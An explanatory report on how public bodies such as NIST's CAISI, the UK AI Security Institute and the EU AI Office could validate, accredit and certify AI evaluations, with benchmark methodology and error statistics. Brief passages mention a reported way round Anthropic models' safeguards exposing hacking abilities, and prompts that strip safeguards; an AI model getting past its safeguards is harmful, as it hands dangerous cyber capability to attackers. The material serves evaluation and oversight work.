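# How public bodies certify AI evaluations under tight budgets and outside pressure

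## What it means to certify an AI evaluation, and who could do it

An AI evaluation is a procedure that measures what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which use a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule so that people can compare systems. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers read them before signing a contract. Since 2023 several governments have also run their own evaluations, mostly to find out whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological or chemical weapon.

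Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that something meets a standard. Certifying an AI evaluation would therefore mean checking the test itself against a written standard and vouching for it publicly. Inspectors already do this for ordinary measuring instruments, but AI tests have no comparable arrangement. In the United States, state officials check petrol pumps and shop scales against specifications that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes, so drivers rarely have to wonder whether a pump measures accurately.

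Take an invented case. A company is about to release a model and reports that the model solved 12 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark of simulated cyberattacks. The company's own safety policy calls for extra safeguards at 20. An official at a health ministry, whose hospitals would be among the likely targets if the model were more capable than that, has to decide whether to rely on the 12. That decision depends on four jobs, which people often run together:

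1. Validating the test: finding out whether a low score on these 100 tasks really shows that a model is poor at cyberattacks.
2. Accrediting the tester: formally recognising that the laboratory that ran the benchmark is competent to do so.
3. Certifying the AI system: stating that this model meets a written requirement, for example a score below 20 with specified safeguards switched on.
4. Deciding on release: settling whether the company may offer the model, to whom and on what conditions.

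These four jobs are meant to make an evaluation trustworthy. Running the evaluation is separate work, and a body can be very good at it without doing any of the four.

Suppose the validation shows that the tasks resemble real intrusions and that models that do well on them are also useful to real attackers. But the laboratory gave the model only ten minutes per task and no debugging tools. With a day and a proper set-up, the same model might have solved 35. The score of 12 then mostly reflects how the laboratory ran the test, and even a good benchmark can't correct for that.

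Now suppose the laboratory repeats its runs, keeps its logs and gets 12 every time, but the benchmark's tasks are short puzzles, while a real attack on a hospital network takes hundreds of linked steps. An accreditor who took the published benchmark as given would have no reason to object, and the official would receive a reproducible score that measures the wrong ability.

A certificate covers one version of a product and one requirement, so it can fail even when the test and tester are sound and the certifier correctly states that the model scored below 20. If the company connects the model to new tools a month later, or an outsider finds a prompt that removes its safeguards, the certificate will still be accurate, but about a product that nobody uses any more. The official also couldn't use it to judge the risk from biological weapons, because the requirement doesn't cover them.

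Whoever decides whether to release a model weighs factors that no benchmark measures, such as its value to the people who defend hospitals against cyberattacks. A model could fail certification and still deserve a limited release to security teams, who would use it to find flaws before attackers do. A minister with no validated test could also block a dangerous model on a hunch and be right.

In June 2026, the US government made something close to a release decision without the other three jobs being done. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed an export licence for its Mythos and Fable models. The department was acting on a report of a way round the models' safeguards that could expose their hacking abilities. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide for a time, and the department lifted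 the controls on 30 June. Nothing in Mills's account suggests that the government waited for a certificate or an accredited laboratory.

### The bodies

NIST is a measurement laboratory inside the US Commerce Department, not a regulator. It cannot make a company submit a model, forbid a release or fine anyone, and its guidance on AI is voluntary unless another law or a contract makes it binding. According to *SI measurement and evaluation*, NIST has tested AI since the late 1960s, starting with automated fingerprint identification, and has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems. It also contributes to voluntary consensus standards, which companies, officials and other interested parties negotiate in standards organisations. NIST's publications carry a standing notice that naming a commercial product does not imply a recommendation, so a good result in a NIST test is not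 an endorsement. Of the four jobs, NIST does part of the validation, through research and guidance on method. It accredits laboratories in some other fields, including cryptographic testing, but it does not certify AI models or decide on their release.

CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, has had three names. It began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The law firm Wiley noted in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order changes the government's vocabulary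 but not the range of technology that federal law covers. "CAISI" here means the centre under any of these names.

The centre has a weak legal basis because it exists at the Commerce Secretary's direction, and Congress has been slow to establish it in statute. The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would do so, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills cleared by committees had reached the House floor.

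NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's tasks: making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, and helping industry write voluntary standards. Companies that let it test a model before release do so by choice. Most of this work is running tests, but one team comes close to validation. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* said the team's work included vetting benchmarks for statistical validity, which is roughly whether the numbers support the conclusions drawn from them. By September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* also listed construct validity (whether the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure) and predictive validity (whether the score predicts performance elsewhere). These are descriptions of a team's activities,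 which fall well short of a scheme in which a benchmark's makers can apply for a verdict.

Other agencies are responsible for the closest thing the United States has to an official threshold test. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, but the order does not assign any outside body to check the benchmark. It also rules out using the process to create a mandatory licence or clearance before release, so the developer decides what follows from the formal designation.

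The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, without an Act of Parliament, and renamed it in February 2025. It gets access to unreleased models by agreement with the companies. It tests models before and after release, publishes research on how to test them, and maintains Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. It also works with CAISI, and NIST lists their joint preliminary assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The institute has said from the start that it is not a regulator, and it does not present its tests as proof that a model is safe. Its research helps others validate tests, but its role does not include accreditation, certification or release decisions.

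The EU AI Office has much more legal force behind it. The European Commission set it up in January 2024 as part of its own administration. The EU's AI Act, passed the same year, puts the Commission in charge of supervising general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, and the Office does that work. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, restrict or withdraw the model from the European market, and fine its provider. It can therefore make a release decision, but normally only after launch, because providers of general-purpose models don't need a permit to release them. The Act requires providers of the riskiest models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but it sets up no procedure for certifying those protocols. For certain other AI products, private organisations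 called notified bodies issue certificates under the Act.

The European standards committees write the documents that such certificates refer to. CEN and CENELEC are associations of national standards bodies, and EU law recognises both as European standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts standards that the Commission has requested in support of the AI Act. Following these standards is voluntary, but a company that follows one the Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. JTC 21 does no testing and none of the four jobs itself, but it could write the standard that someone else uses to validate a test or certify a system.

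### Whether anyone certifies AI evaluations yet

No public body appears to have formally certified an AI evaluation as of December 2026, though this is hard to confirm for every country. The absence is consistent with the mandates of these five bodies, none of which is tasked with issuing such certificates. Private certifiers do certify how a company manages its AI work, but those certificates don't establish whether any particular test is sound.

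The most developed American proposal in this direction is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would have an Under Secretary of Commerce license "independent verification organizations" to assess how well the largest AI developers control catastrophic risks. An applicant would have to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it planned to use. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure acceptable control of those risks.

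This is formally accreditation, because the licence goes to the tester, but it would also involve validation, since nobody could honestly make the finding about the plan without judging the benchmarks in it. The grounds for revoking a licence also involve validation. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if new technology had made the organisation's methods obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if models the organisation had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the organisation had flagged the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. In the invented case, a laboratory that kept using short puzzles after models had moved on to long attacks could lose its licence, however carefully it scored the puzzles.

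The weak point is the Commerce Department office that would have to make these judgements. "Adequate to ensure" is a demanding standard for any current benchmark. Without staff who can tell a good cyber test from a bad one, the department would end up approving any submission with its paperwork in order.

### Institutional capacity

A public body may have a legal mandate without being able to carry it out. Institutional capacity here means a public body's ability to check AI evaluations and stand by its findings. It has six parts, and an outsider can look for evidence of each.

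| Part | What an outsider can observe | What it would mean for the score of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Staff who have built and broken tests in the field in question | Someone notices that the tasks are only puzzles |
| Access to models | The version, tools and settings that the company lets the body use | The body can rerun the test with proper tools |
| Money | Funds for salaries, computing and new test questions | The rerun covers all 100 tasks, several times |
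| Time | Days between access and release | The results arrive before the decision |
| Independence | Who appoints, funds and can overrule the testers | A result of 35 survives complaints from the company or a minister |
| Power to publish | Whether the body can release findings without permission | The health official learns of the 35 |

It's better to keep these separate than to combine them into one grade, because a body often gives up one to get another. Under the voluntary framework in the executive order of June 2026, for example, developers would give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. The agencies gain access and a little time, but they share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order does not require them to tell anyone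 else. A health official could have only the company's figure of 12, even if the NSA had a better one.

An evaluator needs no such bargain to test models whose weights anyone can download. According to NIST's list of its work, CAISI has published several assessments of Chinese models of this kind, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. CAISI did not need the developers' permission to obtain those models, so the developers could not attach conditions to what it published. A long list of published assessments is therefore weaker evidence of capacity than it looks, unless some of them cover models that a company could have withheld.

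Independence is harder to observe than the rest, partly because a certifier needs to be independent of both the companies and politicians. NIST describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government. CAISI's tasks also include guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. The centre can still measure honestly under those instructions, but they give it a stake in how American models compare with foreign ones, which is a reason to want its methods and data made public.

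Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored both the bill to put CAISI into law and the *FRONTIER Act*, withdrew an amendment to raise the centre's funding. Roll Call reported that he conceded nobody could yet say exactly how much money the centre needs to do its job.

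## How a benchmark is checked for what it measures

In January 2026 CAISI published a draft guide to benchmark testing, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff who test AI systems, whether they work for a developer, a customer or an outside testing firm. It covers automated benchmarks, in which software marks the answers. Its nine practices fall into three stages: choosing what to test, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

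An evaluator who follows the guide produces a record that outsiders can use to judge a score. But *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft treats automated benchmarks as best suited to structured, stable tasks with checkable answers, and as weaker where the task is subjective, keeps changing or involves people. Cyberattacks have features of both kinds of task, since software can check whether a model stole a particular file, but a real intrusion also depends on whether staff open a malicious attachment and whether defenders notice.

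### Choosing what to measure

In the first stage, evaluators define the objective of the evaluation and select benchmarks that meet it. The objective should cover both how the result will be used and the ability the score is meant to measure, which researchers call the construct.

The invented model from the previous section solved 12 of 100 simulated cyberattack tasks. If the company says the benchmark measures "help with cyberattacks", that could mean the model's ability to carry out attacks itself or its ability to make human attackers more successful. The model attempts the tasks alone, so the benchmark mainly tests the first ability. A model that fails nearly every task could still explain to a novice the one step they were stuck on.

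To measure help, a tester would give the model to one group of people and compare them with a group who had, say, only a search engine. The difference between the groups is called uplift. On 24 November 2026 CAISI released a separate draft on measuring it, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February. ("SI" is the government's new "super intelligence".)

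Even when the question is only what the model can do alone, someone has to check that the tasks represent that ability. NIST wants evaluators to document whether a benchmark measures the construct directly or only stands in for it. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the EU, published a guide that builds on the NIST draft and gives more of the steps. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to read the test items where they can, compare their coverage with the full range of relevant tasks, and check that the difficulty suits the purpose. If a benchmark is only a stand-in, it advises them to use subject experts and descriptions of likely attacks to argue that the benchmark is related to the construct.

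The network also advises measuring the components of an ability separately. Suppose 70 of the 100 tasks are code-breaking puzzles and 30 involve flaws in web servers, which the health ministry's security staff consider the most likely way into a hospital's systems. If all 12 successes came from the web tasks, the model scored 12% overall but solved 40% of the tasks that matter most to the ministry.

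### Running the test

The second stage has four practices: designing the protocol, writing the code, running the evaluation while tracking its results, and debugging it. The protocol is the full set of procedures, including how the prompts are worded, which tools the model gets and how the software scores its answers.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists NIST's design principles as comparability, external validity (whether test conditions resemble real use), cost control and performance optimisation. These principles conflict. Giving every model the same prompt makes them easier to compare, but a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. Optimisation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to get a model's best performance, costs money and can make test conditions differ between models.

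The International Network handles this by separating scoring from the conditions in which models produce their answers. Every model should be scored the same way, but the conditions depend on what the tester needs to find out. A hospital choosing between two products for routine use might hold the prompt constant, whereas the ministry wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so its tester should tune the set-up.

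A tester who tunes the prompts on the same tasks that produce the final score will overstate what the model can do on new ones. The network therefore recommends splitting the tasks. As a starting point, it suggests two to five for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 100 tasks, that could mean 5, 70 and 25. The company's threshold of 20 in 100 then becomes 5 in 25, and each task moves the score by four percentage points. The network says the absolute number of tasks matters more than these percentages, and a benchmark of 100 may be too small to support both careful tuning and a precise score.

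The time, computing power and tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) available to a model also affect its result. A model allowed more tokens can reason for longer and recover from more mistakes. This matters most for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. Anthropic wrote in an account of its work with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, that two agents with different resources and time limits "aren't taking the same test". Each task in that benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processing power, but Anthropic found that how a tester enforces the limits can change what the benchmark measures. If a tester stops any program the moment it exceeds its memory limit, the benchmark partly tests whether the model writes programs that use little memory.

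Published leaderboards mix results from runs with different token budgets and scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools). Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) examined costs on one leaderboard for agents and found that, on some benchmarks, the most expensive run cost about a thousand times as much as the cheapest, depending on the model, token budget and scaffold. Spending more doesn't guarantee a higher score, but scores obtained on such different budgets are hard to compare.

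Safeguards also make the score of 12 harder to interpret. If the model refused 40 of the tasks, the software would normally count those refusals as failures. The model would have solved 12 of the 60 tasks it attempted, or 20%, and nobody would know how it would have done on the other 40. The network therefore wants testers to record whether safeguards were on and whether anyone tried to get round them.

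Testers discover the refusals by debugging. The network recommends small trial runs, followed by reading the transcripts of failed or odd attempts. It also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores, since a large gap may mean that the tester is using a faulty copy of the model. Matching scores are weaker evidence that the set-up works, because the developer may have made the same mistake.

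### Reporting the result

The last stage consists of analyzing the results statistically, sharing the details and data, and making qualified claims. The analysis should include a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval. NIST suggests that evaluators consider releasing results for each task as well as the total, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

A qualified claim is limited to what was tested. "The model poses little risk to hospitals" doesn't follow from the score of 12. The company could defend a claim such as "With safeguards on, ten minutes per task and no debugging tools, this version solved 12 of 100 short security puzzles at the first attempt." The wording is clumsy, but the ministry's official would immediately see from it what to ask next.

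### Faults in existing benchmarks

CAISI acknowledges that claims about an AI system's abilities often don't match what the benchmark measured. For instance, a high score on a set of mathematics questions may be reported as evidence of mathematical reasoning in general. A 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks, cited by Kili Technology, found widespread gaps between what the tests were said to measure and what they measured. Kili sells benchmark-building services, so it has a commercial interest in that finding, but the finding fits what CAISI says about its own field.

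Scoring faults are easier to demonstrate. The benchmark τ-bench, which simulates customer service, has counted empty responses as successes, so an agent could pass some tasks by doing nothing. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, has too few checks to catch every wrong solution. Faults in the tasks or the scoring can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. Applying a checklist of known faults to CVE-Bench, a security benchmark mentioned in the NIST draft, reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

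Errors in the answer key are especially damaging when a test also measures how well a model predicts its own success. Suppose an agent gets all 20 tasks right and reports 95% confidence on each. If the key is wrong on four of them, the agent's recorded accuracy is 80%, and it looks badly overconfident when it was slightly underconfident. The Princeton University researchers saw this effect on τ-bench. When they removed tasks with known grading errors, the agents' scores for predicting their own success improved in almost every case.

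Most of these examples involve models getting too much credit, but in a test of dangerous abilities, too little credit is the worse error. Anthropic described a flight-booking task in τ2-bench, a related benchmark, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The software marked the attempt as a failure, although Anthropic thought the solution was better for the customer. A cyber benchmark has the same weakness if it gives credit only for the break-in route its makers expected. A model that found another way in would score zero on that task and look less dangerous to the ministry than it is.

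Kili recommends checking questions before release with the procedure behind GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Experts write each question, other experts validate it, and non-experts try to answer it. This catches many bad questions but takes a lot of expert time. It also can't establish that someone who answers the questions well would be good at anything else.

### What commenters wanted changed

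The Princeton comment argues that accuracy alone says too little about how an AI system behaves. Its researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They ran each task five times, and they also varied the wording of the instructions, changed the format of the data and introduced technical faults. Their twelve measures covered four properties:

- consistency: whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task;
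- robustness: whether it copes when conditions change;
- predictability: whether it can tell when it is likely to fail;
- safety: whether it keeps to its constraints, and how much harm its failures do.

Across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only marginally. Agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a connection timing out, but had trouble when the same request was worded differently. The researchers call their findings preliminary and note that they used a limited set of benchmarks. The newest models they tested are about a year old, so the size of the gap between accuracy and reliability today is uncertain.

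Repeated runs can reveal differences between models with the same average score. For example, two models could both average 12 out of 100, with one solving the same 12 tasks every time and the other having a 12% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If each model gets five independent attempts per task, and a task counts as solved when any attempt works, the first model still scores 12. The second scores about 47, because its chance of at least one success on a task is 1 − 0.88⁵, or roughly 0.47.

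A company that wants to automate its customer service would prefer the first model, because the company could learn which tasks not to give it. The health ministry should worry more about the second, because unreliability that would put off a customer may offer little protection against an attacker, who can often try again. NIST's draft notes that high-stakes assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour, but it treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, which seems right for any test that informs a safety decision.

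Civil rights groups were more concerned with the choice of what to test. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations, describes how the alliance tried out the draft. It tested several language models that recommended houses to potential buyers, looking for racial bias and for steering, which means directing people towards different neighbourhoods because of their race. The alliance concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come in the first stage, when the evaluator defines what to measure. A team that doesn't set out to look for discrimination can miss it even if it follows every later practice.

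Staff who checked the trial's raw data by hand also found made-up content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. They found, too, that a test that uses another AI model as the judge stops working if the provider withdraws that model. This matters for certification in any field, because an inspector may need to repeat a test years later. The letter gives no rates for any of these problems, so the trial is better evidence that they happen than of how common they are.

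The groups want evaluations in high-stakes areas to cover both disparate treatment, where a model responds differently to otherwise identical people because of a protected characteristic such as race, and disparate impact, where outcomes are worse for one group even without different treatment. They also ask for results broken down by group, new benchmarks for areas such as housing and lending, human review, field tests and monitoring after release. In their letter, they repeatedly ask NIST to "require" such tests, but NIST can only recommend them in a voluntary guide, even a revised one.

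The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) comes closest to addressing certification. The group, which promotes credentials for AI agents, praises the draft's advice on limiting an agent's tokens, time and spending, but points out that the draft gives little guidance on using the results to award a credential. A certifier would need a pass mark, an independent evaluator, secure handling of the test records and a rule for retesting after a model changes. The group has an interest in such schemes, but the gap is real, since an evaluator could follow all nine of the draft's practices and still not know whether a result of 12 is a pass.

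### Guidance beyond the NIST draft

The International Network's guide is more useful than the NIST draft for an outside tester who wants step-by-step advice on tuning a model or checking an AI judge against human markers. It also warns that deciding to automate can push evaluators towards abilities that software scores easily. But it doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it has no real counterpart to NIST's third stage. It also excludes building new benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and uplift studies, and it refers readers elsewhere for much of the detail on testing agents. It acknowledges that nobody has settled which steps testers with little money should put first.

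Agreement between the two documents shouldn't count as independent confirmation. CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) said the preliminary consensus from the meeting reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft.

NIST launched a broader testing programme, ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), in May 2024 to study AI systems together with the people who use them, and published a report on the pilot in November 2025 (NIST, 2025). ARIA tests the model itself and adds red-teaming and field tests with people. This is close to the mix of methods that the civil rights groups asked for, and it can reveal problems that no fixed set of questions covers. In a field test of a medical chatbot, for example, patients might misread a correct answer and take the wrong dose. However, human testers need recruiting and supervising, and a second group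 may behave differently from the first.

A newer NIST draft, the TEVV-Athlon framework, gives organisations more freedom to design their own tests (TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation"). NIST intends the four-stage method for many kinds of AI, from statistical models to agents. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents it as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026. A hospital could use the method to build a test around its own network and staff, and would probably learn more from it than from 100 generic puzzles. But its results would be hard to compare with another hospital's, and a certifier would have to validate each hospital's test from scratch.

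## How precise a benchmark score is

Running the same benchmark twice rarely gives exactly the same score, and a new set of questions would probably change it again. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) explain how to calculate this uncertainty in NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February. They found that some common calculations give the wrong margin of error, partly because evaluators don't make clear what they are estimating. A score of 80% may mean that the model gets 80% of this benchmark's questions right, or that it would get 80% right on similar questions it hasn't been asked. The margin of error for the second claim is often several times wider.

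### Two kinds of accuracy

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gets question i right on a single run. The benchmark has n questions, and the tester runs each one K times.

Benchmark accuracy is the mean of the pᵢ over the questions in the benchmark:

benchmark accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

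Generalised accuracy is the expected value of pᵢ for a question picked at random from the wider population of similar questions:

generalised accuracy = E[pᵢ]

The tester can estimate both benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy with the same number, the share of correct answers across all n × K runs, but the two estimates have different margins of error. The margin for benchmark accuracy reflects how much the score would vary if the model answered the same questions again. The margin for generalised accuracy also includes the variation from using a new set of questions.

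The health official in the invented case needs generalised accuracy, since attackers won't limit themselves to the benchmark's 100 tasks. An inspector checking whether the company reported its score correctly needs benchmark accuracy. A pass mark such as "below 20" is therefore incomplete unless the standard specifies which of the two it applies to.

The wider population of questions that a benchmark is meant to represent is partly hypothetical. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and acknowledged that these were not a random draw from any population. Most benchmarks are not random samples either, because people choose questions that are hard, recent or easy to mark. The margin of error for generalised accuracy is therefore reliable only to the extent that the benchmark resembles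 a random sample.

### Deriving the margins

A single run of question i scores 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The variance is largest when the model succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds. Averaging K independent runs divides the variance by K.

Let W, the within-question variance, be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the questions. The mean score over n fixed questions then has variance W / nK, and its standard error is the square root of that:

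standard error of benchmark accuracy = √(W / nK)

For generalised accuracy, the choice of questions adds its own variance. Let B, the between-question variance, be the variance of pᵢ across the population. By the law of total variance, the score on a randomly chosen question has variance B + W/K: one part because the question may be easy or hard, and the other because of luck over K runs. Averaging over n independent questions divides the whole sum by n:

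standard error of generalised accuracy = √((B + W/K) / n)

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses this argument to show how much repeated runs can reduce the error in language-model tests. They shrink only W, whereas adding questions shrinks both parts of the error.

The two models from the previous section, which both average 12 out of 100, are the extreme cases. One solves the same 12 tasks every time, so W is zero and a single run gives its exact accuracy on the benchmark. The other has a 12% chance of solving each task, so B is zero and rerunning an old task is as informative as adding a new one.

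A tester who runs each question once can't tell these two models apart, because one run per question gives only the sum of B and W. With two or more runs per question, the tester can estimate W by averaging K/(K − 1) × p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) over all questions, where p̂ᵢ is the observed success rate on question i. Subtracting W/K from the variance of the p̂ᵢ then gives B. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per question were enough for this in their data.

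### A worked example

Suppose a model averages 0.80 on 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, with ten runs of each. Let B be 0.10 and W be 0.06. (They have to add up to 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, the variance of a single answer to a random question.)

The standard error of benchmark accuracy is √(0.06 / 1,980), or about 0.0055. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, or ±1.1 percentage points. For generalised accuracy, the standard error is √((0.10 + 0.006) / 198), or about 0.023, and the 95% interval is ±4.5 percentage points.

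| Questions | Runs of each | Total runs | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 1 | 198 | ±3.4 | ±5.6 |
| 198 | 10 | 1,980 | ±1.1 | ±4.5 |
| 198 | 100 | 19,800 | ±0.3 | ±4.4 |
| 792 | 10 | 7,920 | ±0.5 | ±2.3 |
| 1,980 | 1 | 1,980 | ±1.1 | ±1.8 |

Increasing the number of runs per question from ten to 100 adds 17,820 runs and narrows the interval for generalised accuracy by about a tenth of a point. Even unlimited runs would leave the interval at ±4.4 points. Using four times as many questions, with ten runs each, narrows it to ±2.3 points and takes less than half as many runs as running the original questions 100 times each.

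A tester who treats the original 1,980 answers as if each came from a separate question gets an interval of ±1.8, which is too wide for benchmark accuracy and far too narrow for generalised accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that, on real models, this mistake typically produced intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on their 16-model leaderboard were too close to separate.

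These formulas need a fairly large number of questions. For 12 successes in 100 single attempts, a Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, runs from about 7% to just under 20%. That would barely clear the company's threshold. If the tester used 75 of the tasks for exploration and tuning, as in the split described earlier, and the model solved 3 of the remaining 25, the score would still be 12%, but the interval would run from 4% to 30%.

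The standard has to settle who bears that uncertainty. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at UK AISI, 2025) points out that with a danger threshold of 25%, few people would call a score of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% risky. It argues for basing decisions on probabilities instead of single scores. If a certifier required the whole interval to lie below the threshold, the model would fail the 25-task test, and the company would have a reason to pay for more tasks. If the certifier had to show that the whole interval lay above the threshold before failing a model, almost any model would pass a poorly funded test.

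### Spending a small budget

Repeated runs cannot replace new questions. At most, they remove W entirely, which divides the variance of a single-run score by 1 + W/B. Zhou and colleagues found a median factor of 1.34 across the models on their benchmark, so unlimited runs would have narrowed the median model's interval by 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. These results come from one set of short programming problems at one randomness setting, and agents that take hundreds of steps may well vary more from run to run.

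New questions also cost money, sometimes a lot of it. Suppose a question costs q to write and check, and a run costs r. With a fixed budget, the interval for generalised accuracy is narrowest at

K = √((W / B) × (q / r))

In the worked example, W/B is 0.6. If a question costs as much as 100 runs, it is best to run each question about eight times. But Luettgau and colleagues note that one attempt at some agent tasks can use hundreds of dollars of tokens. If a task costs $2,000 to write and $200 to run, the formula gives 2.4, so the tester should run each task two or three times and spend the rest of the budget on more tasks.

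Cheap variations on old questions improve a score's precision less than their number suggests. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined a mathematics test that generates many variants from each question template, and treated answers to variants of the same template as related. Miller found a similar problem in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for questions that shared a passage made the standard error about three times as large. A body that pays a contractor for 1,000 new cyber tasks should therefore ask how many different weaknesses they involve.

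A more careful analysis can make a comparison between two models more precise without further testing. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%, with standard errors of 2.0 and 1.5 points. Treating the scores as independent gives a difference of 4.1 ± 4.9 points, a range that includes zero. But both models answered the same questions, so Miller would compare them question by question. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, a figure Miller uses for illustration, the margin would fall to ±3.5 points and the range would no longer include zero.

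A tester with a fixed list of tasks can also choose more carefully which ones to repeat. The method in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) splits a budget between covering tasks and repeating some of them, and gives narrower intervals when the repeats agree. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it beat random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, and the median interval was 30.6% narrower for the same 1,100 outputs.

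New questions also make it harder to compare this year's scores with last year's. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked at seven systems that the evaluator METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its test, which estimates how long a task AI can complete. A doubling on the old version corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Costa estimated that reliably detecting a 10% distortion of this kind would take about 23 to 31 systems measured on both versions. A public body that replaces its questions therefore has to budget for running some models on the old test as well.

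### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate generalized linear mixed models, which are established in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version for several AI models that answer the same questions is:

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aⱼ + uᵢ, where uᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that model j gets question i right. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which converts a probability between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value. The ability of model j, aⱼ, is a fixed effect, meaning that the analyst estimates a separate number for each model. The easiness of question i, uᵢ, is a random effect, meaning that the analyst treats the questions as a sample and estimates how widely their easiness varies.

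A model with an ability of 2 solves a question of average difficulty 88% of the time. It solves a hard question with u = −2 half the time and an easy one with u = 2 about 98% of the time. Its generalised accuracy is the average over the whole distribution of questions. If σ is 2, this is about 78%, which is below 88% because hard questions lower the average more than easy ones raise it.

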